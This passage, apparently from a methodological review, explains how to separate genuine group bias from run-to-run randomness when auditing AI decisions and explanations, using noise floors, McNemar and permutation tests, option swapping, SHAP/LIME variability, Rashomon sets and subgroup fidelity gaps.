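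Taking the majority answer of five runs cut the first agent's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (interval 18% to 64%). Voting works well when a model gives the same answer in most runs. If its answer is yes in 90% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but two five-run majorities disagree less than 2% of the time. Voting does not reduce disagreement when the answer is yes in half of the runs.

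Setting the temperature to zero lowered the floor more. Of the four models run locally, three dropped to zero and Phi-3 Mini fell from 23.8% to 2.7%. A hosted model, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 10.0% to 2.4%. Software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of the batch could remove the part of the floor caused by batching, but it is somewhat slower. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving systems have begun to adopt it.

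But if the deployed system samples its answers, an audit at temperature zero tests a different decision rule. Suppose the deployed model approves Emily 51% of the time and Latoya 49%. At temperature zero it always approves Emily and always refuses Latoya, so a two-point gap looks like a 100-point gap. If it approves Emily 40% of the time and Latoya 10%, temperature zero refuses both every time and hides a 30-point gap. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the deployed configuration and measuring its floor even when the temperature is zero.

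### Why a ten-point effect adds only one point

The obvious use of a floor is to compare it with the flip rate, the share of matched pairs in which the decision changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues worked out exactly what that comparison can reveal. Let *p* be the probability that the model says yes to one version of a case and *q* the probability that it says yes to the other. With one independent run of each, the answers differ if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse:

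$$\text{expected flip rate}=p(1-q)+q(1-p)$$

Two runs of the same version differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) for the first and 2*q*(1 − *q*) for the second. These are the two floors. Multiplying everything out gives

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)=\underbrace{\tfrac12\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]}_{\text{average of the two floors}}+\underbrace{(p-q)^2}_{\text{effect squared}}$$

If the name has no effect, *p* equals *q*, the last term vanishes and the expected flip rate equals the floor. If the model instead approves an application 30% of the time under Latoya's name and 40% under Emily's, the floors are 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 and 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which average 0.45. The expected flip rate is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. A gap of ten percentage points, about three times the callback gap that Bertrand and Mullainathan found among employers, therefore raises the expected flip rate one point above the average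 floor.

The problem is worse when a tester measures only one floor. If the tester reruns only Emily's version, the floor is 0.48, while the flip rate between the names is 0.46. Because the flip rate is below the floor, the names appear to have no effect, although the model treats the two applicants quite differently. A flip rate at or below the floor is therefore not evidence that a model is fair.

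A flip rate is hard to interpret without a floor showing how often decisions change through the model's own randomness. In an earlier triage audit, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Bellibatlu and colleagues list that audit among those that gave no floor, so some of the lower rates could be mostly noise. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes a hiring audit with nine fairness measures, confidence intervals and a correction for multiple tests, all computed from a single run with a fixed seed. According to the paper, users need repeated trials before relying on such results, including for legal purposes.

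The FairMedAgent pilot shows how easily randomness can be mistaken for a group difference. With four cases and one run per version, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 actions, while an identical rerun changed 5. The researchers later found that they had reworded the instructions for the reference patient at the prescribing stage, which invalidated even that comparison.

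A tester who can set the sampling seed can avoid some of the noise. *Compared to What?* (2026) cites recent methods that use the same random draws for both versions. For a one-word decision, the tester draws one random number between 0 and 1, and each version's answer is yes if the number is below the model's probability of yes for that version. If those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the answers differ only when the shared number falls between them, so the flip rate is 10%, which equals the size of the effect. The benefit fades in longer answers, because once the two texts diverge, the same random numbers no longer pick comparable words. Bellibatlu and colleagues also had no access to the sampling settings of their two main hosted models.

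### Which way do the answers flip?

Randomness changes decisions in both directions, while a bias against one group changes them mostly in one direction. McNemar's test, the standard signed test for matched yes-or-no decisions, uses this difference. Suppose a tester submits 200 loan applications to three models, once under the name Emily and once under the name Latoya, and each model changes its decision on 20 of them.

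| Model | Only Emily approved | Only Latoya approved | Flip rate | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1.00 |
| B | 14 | 6 | 10% | 0.12 |
| C | 18 | 2 | 10% | 0.0004 |

The test ignores the 180 applications on which the two versions agree. If the name has no effect, each of the 20 flips is equally likely to favour either woman, however unstable the model is. The p-value is the chance that 20 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the flips did. The flip rate is the same for all three models, but only model C gives strong evidence of a difference between the names. The test doesn't require a separate measurement of the floor, and one run of each version is enough. It does require at least six flips, because with fewer the result can't be significant at the usual 5% level, even if every flip favours the same woman.

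The imbalance is also more sensitive to small effects than the flip rate. With approval probabilities of 0.4 for Emily and 0.3 for Latoya, 28% of pairs should favour Emily and 18% Latoya, a difference that matches the full ten-point gap in approval probability.

Bellibatlu and colleagues used the disagreement rates they had measured to simulate a ten-point shift in every case. McNemar's test detected the shift in 15% of simulations with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. They then raised the probability by ten points in half the cases and lowered it by ten in the rest. The flip rate barely changed (11.7% against 12.2%), but with 300 cases the test detected an effect in only 5.2% of simulations, about as often as expected by chance.

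A lender's model could behave this way if it favoured Emily for business loans and Latoya for car loans. A tester who suspects this can test each type of loan separately, provided the categories are fixed in advance. Finding an effect in a single application takes many runs of both versions. Just estimating a probability near one half to within ten percentage points either way takes about 100 runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues also advise mixing the runs of the two versions in random order and recording the time of each, because a provider may update a hosted model without notice.

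### Six groups are always further apart than two runs

Many audits compare several groups at once and report the spread, the gap between the highest and lowest score that one candidate receives under different names. Testers need to know how large a spread chance alone would produce. If they compare the observed spread with the typical difference between two identical runs, they are guaranteed to find an apparent disparity.

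Dice show why. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average. Among six dice, the highest and lowest differ by 4.1 on average, although nobody has loaded any of them. More draws give more chances of an extreme one. Morla and colleagues proved the general result for scores. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected spread is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, so

$$\frac{\text{expected spread of six groups}}{\text{expected difference of two runs}}=\frac{2.534}{1.128}\approx 2.25$$

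when the groups do not differ at all. The factor is 1.5 for three groups and 2.73 for ten. A similar inflation affects the share of candidates whose yes-or-no decision is not the same for all six names. If the model says yes to a candidate 10% of the time whatever the name, six runs fail to agree 46.9% of the time and two runs disagree 18% of the time, a factor of 2.6.

*AgentFairBench* reports finding this error in its own early draft, which had presented a ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity when nearly all of it was this artefact. The remedy is to simulate six draws from the model's measured run-to-run noise and use their spread as the baseline. This reduced the number of results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10. Several of those ten came from a model whose outputs barely changed between runs, and dividing by a noise level near zero makes even a small spread look very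 large.

### Shuffling the labels

A randomization test avoids dividing by the noise. Suppose a model scores one candidate 71, 74, 70, 73, 72 and 75 under six names. If the names carry no information for the model, those six scores could equally well have fallen to the names in any other order. A computer can therefore shuffle the group labels within each candidate's set of scores, recalculate the difference between groups and repeat this thousands of times. If *B* is the number of shuffles,

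$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one}}{1+B}$$

Shuffling within each candidate matters because some candidates are stronger than others, and mixing their scores would break the matching. The method does not require the noise to be normally distributed. For two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it amounts to McNemar's test.

Shuffling the group labels cannot test the spread between a candidate's highest and lowest scores, because the spread stays the same. If a candidate's scores are 71, 74, 70, 73, 72 and 75, the spread is 5 however the labels are assigned, so the p-value is always 1. Morla and colleagues instead average each group's scores over all candidates and use the gap between the highest and lowest averages. This gap can reveal a small penalty that recurs across candidates, which the spread can miss, and it averages out large differences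 that favour a different group each time. The two methods flagged different results in *AgentFairBench*, so reporting only one would have been misleading.

### Could the test have found anything?

A test may find no disparity because the model is fair, because the test is too weak or because the code is broken. Planting a known disparity helps rule out broken code. Morla and colleagues feed their program the output of a fake model that subtracts 25 points whenever a candidate has a name from their list for Black women, and check that the program reports a gap. They also use a second fake model that ignores names, for which the program must report a gap of exactly zero.

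A penalty of 25 points on a 100-point scale is easy to detect, so passing this check is little evidence that the analysis would detect subtle bias. The check also tests only the calculations that use the planted scores. In a different part of the analysis, the team found that their code had kept only the last of several repeated runs, and an almost significant result disappeared once they included the others.

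A researcher can find out how small an effect a test can detect by planting disparities of various sizes in simulated data and counting how often the test finds them. Morla and colleagues did this for the randomization test with six groups, one of them at a disadvantage. They measured the disadvantage in standard deviations of the model's run-to-run noise. If repeated scores for the same candidate have a standard deviation of four points, a disadvantage of 0.5 is two points.

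| Candidates | Runs per name | Detects a disadvantage of 0.8 | Detects a disadvantage of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |

Testing 50 candidates with two runs each, or 36 with three, raises the detection rate for the smaller disadvantage to 97%. The two designs need a similar number of calls, 100 and 108 per group. The researchers prefer the three-run design because the third run also gives a better estimate of the noise, which can't be estimated from one run per name.

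Yes-or-no decisions carry less information than scores, so they need more cases. McNemar's test uses only the cases where the decision flips, and a stable action produces few of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues use the noise floors in FairMedAgent to calculate that noise alone would produce 25 flips, an illustrative target, in about 140 cases for caution with controlled drugs but 1,125 for intensive care. A floor estimated from a few cases is a poor basis for such planning. Their estimate of the cases needed for an average action rose from 184 to 289 when they replaced a floor estimated from four cases with one estimated from sixteen.

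If a test with a large enough sample still finds no significant difference, an equivalence test can show whether any remaining difference is too small to matter. The tester sets a margin below which a difference would be negligible and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. Young and Matthews could conclude that every difference in the pain scores their models assigned was within one point on a ten-point scale, and within a quarter of a point for 237 of 238 comparisons on one set of cases. This is far more informative than their result for opioid decisions, where they could say only that the differences were not significant.

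### Swap the options, rerun, read the probabilities

A model can give the same answer on every identical rerun and still base it on something irrelevant, such as which option comes first. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) designed a protocol that measures both repeatability and the effect of option order. They used it to audit twelve "System One" decision models across 1.64 million decisions. These models pick from a fixed list of options and usually attach a probability to each, and software can act on their answers without human review.

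The "swap" step presents each question twice, exchanging two of the answer options the second time. One question from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes a neighbourhood with a rich part and a poor part and asks which group uses drugs. The correct response is "Can't answer". Laya, a small open model, chose option A with a probability of 0.83 when A was "poor people" and 0.84 when A was "rich people". An audit using only the first order would have mistaken this preference for option A for a prejudice against the poor.

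For the "replicate" step, the researchers reran ten configurations with the questions in a different random order, which changed the batches, and again with a fixed batch size. Nearly all ran at temperature zero. Each kind of rerun changed 0.52% of decisions overall, and at most about 4% for any one model. None of the 454,372 answers with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed between the reshuffled runs. Swapping the options changed from 0% to 72.6% of answers, depending on the model and the topic. Rerunning the questions without swapping the options would have made these models seem very stable.

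Averaging results over the two orders removes the advantage of coming first, but the average can mislead when reported alone. When asked whether the first of two sentences was the more stereotypical, Qwen3.5-9B almost always answered yes. It therefore identified the stereotypical sentence 100% of the time when that sentence came first and 0.5% of the time when it came second. The average is almost exactly 50%, which makes the model look neutral and hides its bias toward answering yes.

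The last step, "read the mass", adds up the probabilities of all the options instead of counting only the winners. Where a model reports its probabilities, this avoids sampling noise. If a model returns 0.3 for one name and 0.4 for another, the ten-point gap is visible after a single call for each. This step can also reveal a leaning that doesn't show in the decisions. Jev, a commercial model, declined to choose a group in 99.5% of BBQ's ambiguous questions, so its official bias score was close to zero. Yet on a question about whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, it put 0.64 on declining, 0.36 on the judge and nothing on the cook. Its probabilities leaned towards the stereotype in all eleven of the benchmark's categories.

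That leaning would rarely show in software that acts only on the top answer, but it could matter once a developer ranks people by probability or removes the option to decline. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an independent test in which Jev, when it could not decline unanswerable questions, chose stereotyped answers with a confidence of 0.79.

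## Does the same decision always get the same explanation?

A lender's model can reject the same applicant every time while the explanation for the rejection changes. This can happen because the explanation method samples at random or the tester switches to another method. It can also happen when the lender retrains the model or replaces it with a different type that reaches the same decision. An auditor comparing explanations between groups needs to know how much each of these factors changes the explanation before attributing a difference to sex or race.

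### Two runs, two lists of reasons

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a credit applicant whom a neural network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. They ran the same SHAP program five times on the same model and application. One run ranked the amount of credit, existing credits and the length of the loan highest. Another ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest, so the two runs had none of their top three reasons in common.

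| Feature | Runs with the feature in the top three | Best and worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | 3 of 5 | 1 and 4 |
| Checking account | 3 of 5 | 1 and 5 |
| Credit amount | 3 of 5 | 1 and 6 |
| Credit history | 3 of 5 | 3 and 11 |
| Loan duration | 2 of 5 | 2 and 5 |
| Existing credits | 1 of 5 | 2 and 11 |

This applicant is an extreme case. For a typical applicant in the same German dataset, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs. When one decision has several valid but different explanations, this is called explanation multiplicity.

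The explanation varies because SHAP fills in features it treats as unknown with values from a sample of other people, called the background, and averages the results. The loan example used a single background applicant, who earned 40,000 and owed 8,000, and this gave income a share of −18 and debt −8. Suppose the background applicant instead earns 36,000 and owes 4,000, which gives a score of 80. Income then lowers the score by 8 if it comes first and by 12 if it comes after debt, so its share is the average, −10. Debt lowers the score by 18 if it comes first and by 22 if it comes after income, so its share is −20, and debt replaces income as the main reason.

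If half the background resembles the first of these two people and half resembles the second, income and debt both get −14. In a random sample of 100 people, income becomes the main reason if 52 resemble the first person, and debt becomes the main reason if 48 do. Each score differs by less than half a point between the two samples, but the letter to the applicant gives a different main reason.

SHAP programs often take a second shortcut by using only some of the possible groups of known features. The exact calculation needs the model's output for every group. The 16 features in the German data form 65,536 groups, and the program used at most 1,024 of them.

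Hwang and colleagues tested five types of model on four datasets. They drew 100 background rows for each run, a number common in SHAP's tutorials, and compared every pair of the five runs. They judged the differences against two artificial baselines. One divides a fixed total among the features at random, to show how much two unrelated sets of shares would differ. The other makes two slightly scrambled copies of a single ranking, to show how much two noisy copies would differ.

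Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the random baseline in the size of the shares, but many did in the top three features. For the neural network used in the example, the rate was 24% to 30% on three datasets and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers. Replacing one of the three features is enough to exceed the ranking baseline, so these percentages are how often the top three changed. On Give Me Some Credit, even the main reason differed in 42.9% of pairs, compared with 4.4% on the German data. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable explanation.

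Larger samples remove much of this disagreement. With 1,600 background rows instead of 100, the 49% fell to 19%. On a diabetes dataset with only eight features, the program could try every group of features, and using the whole training set as background removed the disagreement entirely. On the German data, 9% to 13% of pairs still differed with the full background, probably because the program was still sampling groups. The obstacle is computing time, since a single run over 9,000 borrowers with 100 background rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

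A remedy that needs less computation is to replace the background with a fixed summary, such as the centres of clusters of similar people. This made the runs agree with one another but not with the full calculation, so a tester who checked only for stability would have chosen the worse method. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres had a different top three from the full-background explanation, compared with 6% of those based on random samples.

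### Another method may answer another question

Explanation methods often disagree about the same model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found median rank correlations below 0.5 between methods that people treat as interchangeable. According to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), practitioners settle these disagreements with ad hoc rules.

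Two explanations of the same decision can differ and both be correct, as in the original loan example. SHAP ranks income as the main reason for the refusal. LIME, fitted to copies very close to the applicant, ranks debt first because another thousand of debt removes 3 points, while another thousand of income adds only 2. The rankings differ because SHAP compares the applicant with a typical one, while LIME estimates the effect of a small change to the applicant's current values.

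Two versions of SHAP can also differ in how they fill in unknown features. In the earlier example, a lender's model uses postcode in place of income. If SHAP fills in postcodes without regard to income, income gets zero credit. If it fills in only postcodes that are common among people with the applicant's income, income gets some credit, because knowing it helps predict the score. Researchers call the first choice "true to the model" and the second "true to the data". The first is better for finding out what the lender's model used.

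*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends treating a difference between two methods as real disagreement only if they explain the same output at the same level of detail, use the same reference values and fill-in rule, and have small sampling errors. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness. Agreement is a reasonable first screen, but methods can also agree because they share an assumption that does not fit the model.

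### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Retraining changes the model itself. The Rashomon set is the set of all models about as accurate as the best one, and the name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If *L(f)* is the error of model *f*, *L\** is the lowest error of any model in the family *F*, and ε is the tolerance, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f\in F:\ L(f)\le L^*+\varepsilon\}$$

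If the best model is wrong 15% of the time and the tolerance is one percentage point, every model with an error of up to 16% belongs to the set. Nobody can list all such neural networks, so researchers train many and keep those within the tolerance.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained networks in pools of 100 on three tabular and two image datasets. Within each pool, they varied the random starting weights, the order of the training data, dropout (which switches off random parts of the network during training), or all three. They then measured how many of the most important features two networks shared when both gave the same answer to the same input.

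On the tabular data, varying the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap between explanations. It also often produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because accuracy varied more and fewer networks came close to the best. The number of good models is therefore a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. On images, the source of randomness mattered less. The tabular tasks were recognising spoken letters, handwritten digits and waveforms, so the size of the effect in lending remains unknown.

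A developer's deliberate choices can affect a model's explanations as much as chance does. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regression models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. The models differed in which patients they trained on and in the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed in accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes for strongly penalised models in 73 of 100 divisions of the data, but never for weakly penalised ones.

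Averaging the explanations did not solve the problem. Bensmail simulated 50 researchers who each fitted models with a range of penalties, averaged the models' explanations and reported the top 50 genes. For 43 of the researchers, the reported list combined genes from strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any single model they had fitted, so it did not describe any of the models whose accuracy they had measured.

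Bensmail also rebuilt a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation and refitted it on 20 resamples of 915 tumours. The explanations for each refit covered different test patients, so the patients might have caused the differences between explanations. To check, Bensmail compared explanations on small groups of 40 patients. Explanations from one model for two different groups shared about 47 of 50 genes, while explanations from two models for the same group shared only about 10.

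By contrast, boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, gave nearly the same explanation each time Bensmail retrained them on the tumour data with a new random seed. The other models' explanations may differ because genes are correlated, so a model can use one gene in place of another without losing accuracy. Compressing the genes into uncorrelated components left a single shared explanation, although compression also discards information.

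### Two types of model, one prediction

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared four tree-based models with logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, on 24 datasets. Where all five models predicted the same outcome for a case, the study compared their SHAP rankings in pairs, for a total of 93,510 comparisons. Its measure was Spearman's rank correlation,

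$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of features and *d* is the difference between a feature's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly reversed rankings give −1. Suppose two loan models refuse the same applicant and rank five features as follows.

| Feature | Rank in model A | Rank in model B | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Debt | 2 | 1 | 1 |
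| Years in job | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Savings | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Age of account | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Thackshanaramana counts a correlation below 0.5 as substantial disagreement, and 35.4% of the comparisons were below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

The measure gives every position in the ranking the same weight, so it is poorly suited to refusal letters. ρ would be 0.9 if model B only swapped income and debt, even though the main reason had changed, but 0 if it kept income as the main reason and reversed the other four. The study's comparison of top-three features is easier to interpret. 76.8% of pairs differed on at least one of these features, but only 8.0% had none in common.

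Different explanations for the same prediction can greatly change the findings of a fairness audit. Logistic regression and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, predicted the same income bracket for each of 200 people. Sex was consistently among the top three features for logistic regression, while the top three for XGBoost were marital status, relationship and occupation. An auditor would flag sex for logistic regression but not for XGBoost.

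Thackshanaramana attributes the gap to the type of model. A linear model cannot represent a rule like the lender's extra penalty for low income combined with high debt, so it must spread that effect over separate features. But the study also used different versions of SHAP for trees and logistic regression, and the two versions may fill in unknown features differently. When it used LIME for both model types on five datasets, the gap in average correlation was 0.08 instead of 0.26. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's own linear approximation, but the study does not cleanly separate the effect of the model from that of the explainer.

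Its strongest-looking control has a similar weakness. Pairs of XGBoost models trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, and the paper presents this as proof that training randomness plays no part. Bensmail notes that boosted trees are the same every time unless the developer sets them to sample rows or columns. The default settings do no such sampling, so the study was probably comparing identical models. In another of its experiments, 34.4% of pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially, not far below the 40% to 49% for pairs of models of different types.

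### Testing explanations without a correct answer

A tester rarely has a correct explanation to compare these lists with. Metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, instead checks relations that should hold between outputs. For example, a tester who does not know the sine of 37 degrees can still check that a program gives the same value for 37 and 143 degrees. A tester can likewise change the name on a loan application and check that the decision stays the same.

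Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb applied five such relations to SHAP and LIME in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026). They trained 85 models to predict house prices and another 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those with an error within 15% of the lowest. This left 16 house-price models and 27 wine-quality models, which they tested on 50 inputs per dataset. The table shows how often each relation failed with SHAP.

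| What should hold | House prices | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the output more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 26% |
| If two models have the same top feature, changing it moves both outputs in the same direction | 1% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own than the other model is | 76% | 66% |
| Changing a feature with almost no weight has almost no effect | 33% | 28% |
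| The top two features move the output in proportion to their weights | 51% | 70% |

The third row is the most relevant to disagreement between models. Two models had different top features in only 10% to 12% of comparisons, but when they did, their behaviour usually did not match the difference. The pass rate was close to that expected from random explanations. Spieker and colleagues conclude that such differences are often artefacts of the explainer.

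That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the test supports, because a correct explanation can fail these relations. As the loan example showed, the feature with the larger SHAP share may not be the one whose change moves the score more. An applicant with exactly typical debt would get a debt share of zero, but more debt would still lower the score. The relations, like LIME, measure how the score responds to a further change, and SHAP does not. The researchers shift every feature by the same number of standard deviations, which makes the comparison fairer but does not remove this mismatch. They treat a failure as a reason to investigate, not as proof that the explainer is faulty.

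LIME ranked the same feature first for almost all the models, so the third relation hardly ever applied to LIME's explanations. The models may really have relied on that feature, or LIME's simple approximation may have hidden differences between the models.

### A bad explanation, or a good one of another model?

Explanations can disagree because they are unreliable or because each correctly describes a different model. When only the explainer's random seed changes, the model stays the same, so the two lists are rough estimates of the same quantity, and a larger sample should bring them together. The different gene lists from Bensmail's logistic regressions are the clearest example of real differences between models, because SHAP uses no random sampling for these models and only the penalty varied within each data split.

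Thackshanaramana proposes averaging the rank correlations across several models that agree on a decision, and not treating any one explanation as definitive if the average is below 0.5. A low average shows that the reason for a refusal depends on the lender's choice of model as well as on the applicant's finances. The proposal confuses this with whether the refusal letter is accurate. The letter has to describe the model that the lender used, and it can do so accurately even if every other model would have given another reason. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) makes a related point in its title, that a lender cannot call a model's explanations stable without naming the method that produced them.

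A single run of one explainer on one model is therefore weak evidence for an auditor comparing subgroups. If the main reason differs between Emily's and Latoya's versions of an application in 43% of matched pairs, the difference may not come from the names, because two runs on identical applications differed that often on Give Me Some Credit. The auditor needs a rerun baseline for explanations, like the instability floor for decisions, and should check whether a reason such as debt comes first more often for one name than the other.

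Using the same background sample and random seed for both names removes much of this noise, but the result then depends on that one sample. If the sample contains many people with low debts, debt will get a larger share for everyone. Debt will then replace income as the main reason most often in whichever group has more applicants for whom the two were nearly tied, which could look like unequal treatment. Repeating the comparison with several shared samples would show whether the gap between the groups persists.

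More runs cannot show whether the finding holds for another model. Sex may be missing from the main reasons for the decisions of the lender's boosted trees and still appear among those for a logistic regression that replaces them, even if both models refuse the same people. The auditor also needs to choose the explainer and its rule for filling in unknown features in advance. Otherwise, the auditor could try several methods and report the one that shows the smallest gap.

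## Are feature-based explanations equally accurate for every subgroup?

An explanation method can give the same result on every run and still be wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose a lender uses a surrogate model to explain its decisions on 1,000 applicants, 800 from a majority group and 200 from a minority. The surrogate reproduces the black box's decision for 95% of the majority and 80% of the minority. That makes 760 + 160 = 920 matches, so the lender can truthfully report a fidelity of 92%, even though fidelity is 15 percentage points lower for the minority than for the majority.

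Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, proposed two measures of such gaps. If *F_j* is the fidelity for group *j*, *F̄* the fidelity for everyone together and *G* the number of groups, then

$$\text{largest shortfall}=\max_j\,(\bar F-F_j),\qquad \text{mean gap}=\frac{2}{G(G-1)}\sum_{j<k}|F_j-F_k|$$

The largest shortfall is how far the worst-served group falls below the average, here 92 − 80 = 12 points. The mean gap is the average difference across all pairs of groups. With two groups there is only one pair, so the mean gap is 15 points. If the lender added a third group with a fidelity of 90%, the pairs would differ by 15, 5 and 10 points and the mean gap would fall to 10, even though the explanations would be no more accurate for the minority.

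The shortfall also depends on group size. With two groups, it equals the gap multiplied by the better-served group's share of the population (15 × 0.8 = 12). If both groups had 500 people, the same gap would give a shortfall of 7.5, because a larger worst-served group pulls the average down. Publishing each group's fidelity alongside the gap or the shortfall is safer.

An auditor might also use the surrogate to look for bias in the black box, in which case the direction of the surrogate's errors matters. Suppose the black box approves 60% of the majority and 40% of 200 minority applicants, and the surrogate's errors on the majority cancel out. If the surrogate approves 40 minority applicants whom the black box refused, its minority approval rate is 60% and it shows no disparity. If it instead approves 20 whom the black box refused and refuses 20 whom the black box approved, it shows the full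 20-point disparity but still misdescribes the decisions for 40 people. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, the surrogate's disparity differs from the black box's by exactly the difference between the two groups' average signed errors.

### The first audits

Balagopalan and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. They explained both models with LIME, SHAP and two global surrogates. The surrogates were a small decision tree and a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. The table gives the neural network's gaps in percentage points.

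| What the model predicts (groups) | LIME, largest shortfall | LIME, mean gap | Tree, largest shortfall | Tree, mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income (2 sexes) | 6.9 | 20.6 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam (5 racial groups) | 21.4 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care (2 sexes) | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending (2 racial groups) | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 2.3 |

For the logistic regression, LIME's gaps never exceeded 2.4 points, probably because LIME uses a linear approximation and the model is already close to linear.

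The group with the least accurate explanations can be the majority. In the income data, that group's shortfall from the overall average is a third of the gap between the two groups, so the better-explained group must make up about a third of the people. Women are about a third of that dataset, which means LIME was less accurate for men.

SHAP had no gap on any dataset, but only because its shares always sum to the model's output, so adding them up reproduces every decision even if the individual shares are wrong. Gaps appeared when the researchers limited SHAP to fewer features, as a lender does when it lists only the main reasons.

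The size of the accuracy gap between subgroups can depend on how fidelity is measured. For the intensive-care data, the decision tree's rate of agreement with the logistic regression differed between the sexes by 1.2 points, but its AUROC, another common measure, differed by 8.1 points. AUROC is the chance that the surrogate ranks a patient who the black box predicts will die above one who it predicts will survive. When the black box predicts few deaths, a surrogate can agree with nearly all its decisions by always predicting survival, a failure that AUROC detects.

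The attempted remedies had mixed results. The researchers fitted LIME's line, then refitted it with extra weight on the altered copies it had got wrong. This narrowed the neural network's gaps on three datasets but not on the reoffending data, and gaps of one to two points remained. They also trained the decision tree on equal numbers from each group, which helped little overall and considerably widened the gap for the logistic regression on the intensive-care data.

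### Other ways for an explanation to be worse

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) examined other properties of explanations besides fidelity. They used "stability" only for how small changes to the input affect an explanation, and "consistency" for agreement between reruns. They compared men with women in a German credit dataset and a student dataset, and racial groups in records of US criminal defendants. Three of their six explanation methods need access to the model's internals.

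| Property | How they measured it | Tests with a significant group gap |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity, logistic regression only | Overlap between the explanation's top five features and the model's own | 2 of 18 |
| Fidelity, any model | Change in the prediction when features outside the top five shift slightly | 11 of 36 |
| Stability | Change in the explanation when all features shift slightly | 5 of 36 |
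| Consistency | Change in the explanation on a rerun | 1 of 36 |
| Sparsity | Number of features with more than a negligible weight | 11 of 36 |

Of the 162 tests, 30 (18.5%) found a significant gap, compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% level. Some of the gaps are therefore probably real, but the study can't show which. Each test compared five trials from each of two groups, so its p-value could not fall below about 0.008. Too few results reached that minimum for any to remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The five trials were also random splits of the same data, which makes them weaker evidence than five separate samples of people would be.

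A gap on one measure did not reliably predict gaps on the others. Of the 20 combinations of method, model and dataset with a significant gap, half had a gap on only one measure. An auditor who checks only fidelity could miss that one group's explanations change whenever a trivial detail changes. A doctor who notices these changes might stop trusting the model for that group, rightly or wrongly.

Dai and colleagues treat sparsity differently from the other properties. If a lender's model uses two features to assess most men and six to assess most women, accurate explanations will be longer for women. This gap reflects a difference in the model, which may or may not be justified.

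### Classifiers that read text

These audits used tables of numbers and categories, whereas *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) tested text classifiers. The researchers applied six explanation methods to five language models, all small by current standards, and scored the explanations on seven measures of faithfulness, complexity and sensitivity to small changes. Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female inputs, 72.4% showed a significant difference. In 54.8%, the difference was also at least a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers count as considerable.

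These rates are far higher than those in the 2022 study, partly because of the tasks. In two of the four datasets, the model had to identify the gender in sentences such as "He takes her to a hospital". The male and female versions had different correct answers, so any gap between the genders was also a gap between the two answers. The court records are closer to a real decision, because the model predicted reoffending and gender was only one detail. On these records, 63% of runs still showed a significant gap on the two standard faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. When the measures partly masked words instead of deleting them, the figure was below 40%.

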